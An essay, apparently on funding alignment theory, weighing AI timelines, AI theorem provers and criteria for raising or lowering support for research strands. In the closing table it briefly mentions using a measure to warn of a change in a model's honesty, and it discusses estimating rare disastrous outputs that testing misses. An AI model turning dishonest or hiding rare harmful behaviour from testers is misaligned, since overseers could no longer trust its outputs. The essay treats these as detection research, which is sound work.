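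### Years instead of decades

The programmes in the historical cases had plenty of time. Neural networks took 55 years to go from Rosenblatt's first report to the ImageNet result, and 30 years passed between Karikó's first grant application and the COVID-19 vaccines. In his 2008 post, Yudkowsky used the early history of neural networks to argue for starting alignment theory early. He counted 17 years from the perceptron to backpropagation, and wrote that if he hadn't known the history, he would have expected that step to take a few days at most.

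Alignment theory may have much less time. Resolution's founders think superintelligence could arrive in the next few years. Levine cites a measure of the longest software tasks that AI systems complete about half the time, based on how long those tasks take people. This task length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster recently, reaching about sixteen hours in May 2026. At seven months per doubling, it would reach a working month of 160 hours about two years later. But succeeding half the time on well-defined software tasks is still far from doing most jobs.

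*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, a 2025 essay by someone who works on alignment theory, gives a slower forecast. The author doubts that AI will automate more than a few per cent of the economy by 2033, but deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which is a large part of why others expect faster progress.

A simple model shows how much the disagreement matters. Suppose superintelligence has a fixed chance of arriving each year, and the theory is useful only if researchers finish it first. The table uses invented figures to give the chance that they finish in time.

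| Time the theory needs | Fast forecast: 20% chance a year | Slow forecast: 3% chance a year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 3.5% | 63% |
| 5 years | 33% | 86% |

The fast forecast gives even odds of superintelligence in about three years, and the slow one in about 23 years. A backer who finds them equally believable would give a fifteen-year programme a 33% chance of finishing in time, with nearly all of that chance coming from the slow forecast. Backing slow theoretical work is therefore mostly a bet that the fast forecast is wrong. If the theory has a 2% chance of being sound, multiplying the two chances gives an overall chance of success of about 0.7%.

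Gillen seems to agree about the timing. He thinks his team's research, like most work on AI safety, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he generally puts a higher priority on delaying superintelligence. A delay would help theory in the same way as a forecast of slower AI progress. The model is also too pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves out the benefit of partial results that help other researchers sooner.

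Cutting the work from fifteen years to five makes it about nine times as likely to succeed in time under the fast forecast, but only 1.4 times as likely under the slow one. So a tool that speeds up theory is worth most to people who expect to have little time.

### Has the missing tool arrived?

AI systems that prove theorems could be that tool. OpenAI used its model GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than half a century, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. The conjecture states that if a network of points and lines can lose any one line without splitting, then some collection of loops uses every line exactly twice.

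Willison (2026) reported that an internal version of OpenAI's next model had solved ten problems whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade. OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each and published versions of the solutions in Lean. Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. If it had spent the same amount on each of ninety failures, the average cost per solution would have been about $20,000, which is still cheap.

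Selection was a problem in earlier work too. In *First Proof submissions*, OpenAI admitted that people had picked some of its answers to a set of research problems as the best of a few attempts. Choosing the successes makes an AI system look more reliable than it is, but it doesn't invalidate a proof that Lean has checked.

There is much less evidence that AI has advanced alignment theory. The clearest case is Duclaux and colleagues' work on programs like FairBot, which included an automated system that writes proofs that pairs of programs cooperate. According to the essay on superhuman mathematics, AI is already helping with theoretical alignment work, but the essay gives no details. In the online discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, Levine says that Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems for a public collection he started. These are all modest compared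 with solving a problem that had held up alignment theorists for years.

Part of the difficulty is practical. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, an essay from around the end of 2024, predicted that AI would write nearly superhuman proofs in Lean within months, and urged each theorist to prepare 100 to 1,000 questions for it. The date was probably too early, though the 2026 results suggest that the direction was right. The author, an undergraduate, then spent a few weeks learning Lean and found that nobody had translated most of the necessary concepts into it, including the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The project soon became too big for one student. A backer could fund the translation cheaply, and it would be useful whichever company builds the best theorem-prover.

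A harder problem is that the main obstacle may be choosing good definitions rather than finding proofs. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Logical induction is evidence for this, since most of its useful properties followed from one well-chosen condition.

Some participants in the online discussion thought many problems in agent foundations were either badly defined or too hard to solve. One example was how to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. An agent may need to work out what would happen if a program returned 0, even though the program provably always returns 1. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the question has no useful answer. Someone has to decide what counts as a sensible answer before a theorem-prover can help.

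Lean also can't check whether a formal statement captures what people meant. Levine describes an imaginary tool that gives a correct proof of something weaker than the mathematician intended. In alignment, such a mistake could be dangerous, because people might trust a system based on a guarantee that doesn't cover the failure they fear.

Theorem-provers handle precise conjectures best, so they should help some strands more than others. Research on heuristic arguments has produced such conjectures in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. The learning-theoretic agenda also has many precise questions. Agent foundations probably has fewer, and Gillen is unsure how much AI will speed up his team. Singular learning theory needs better measurements at least as much as proofs.

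### What should change a backer's mind

By the end of 2028, theorists will have had these tools for more than two years. The table suggests which evidence available by then should raise or lower support.

| Strand | Raise support if | Lower support if |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | A new definition leads to a prediction about trained models, and an outside team confirms it | AI solves its precise problems, but nobody can connect the answers to a trained model |
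| Learning-theoretic agenda | An algorithm with a proved guarantee runs on a realistic task and makes fewer serious errors than standard methods | It produces only more guarantees for learners that nobody can run |
| Natural abstractions | A test fixed in advance finds matching concepts in networks with different designs and training data | The matches disappear when the training data differ |
| Heuristic arguments | Estimates from the weights beat equally expensive sampling at finding rare outputs | Sampling still wins, especially as models grow |
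| Singular learning theory | λ gives warning of a change in a model's honesty that simpler measures miss | Better estimates of λ add nothing to ordinary measures of curvature |

Alignment theory could matter because heuristic arguments might estimate, from a model's weights, the risk of outputs too rare for random testing to find reliably. If a model produces a disastrous output once in a billion uses, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Researchers could first try the method on a smaller model, choosing outputs rare enough to make the estimate difficult but common enough to check it with a very long run of tests.

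Theorists and critics should agree on exact thresholds before the work starts. If agent foundations fails to meet them by 2028, that should matter less to a backer who expects superintelligence to take decades, since five people can't be expected to finish such a theory in two years. A backer who expects superintelligence by 2030 would have little reason to keep waiting.

The conditions on Resolution's extra $52 million concern hiring and computing needs, not research results. Its founders also hope to raise at least ten times their original target of $100–150 million if they can show success across many lines of research. Funders should ask for separate results from each line. Otherwise, a success in singular learning theory could be used to justify more money for agent foundations, much as McClintock's discovery of transposition could have been taken as support for her theory of control.
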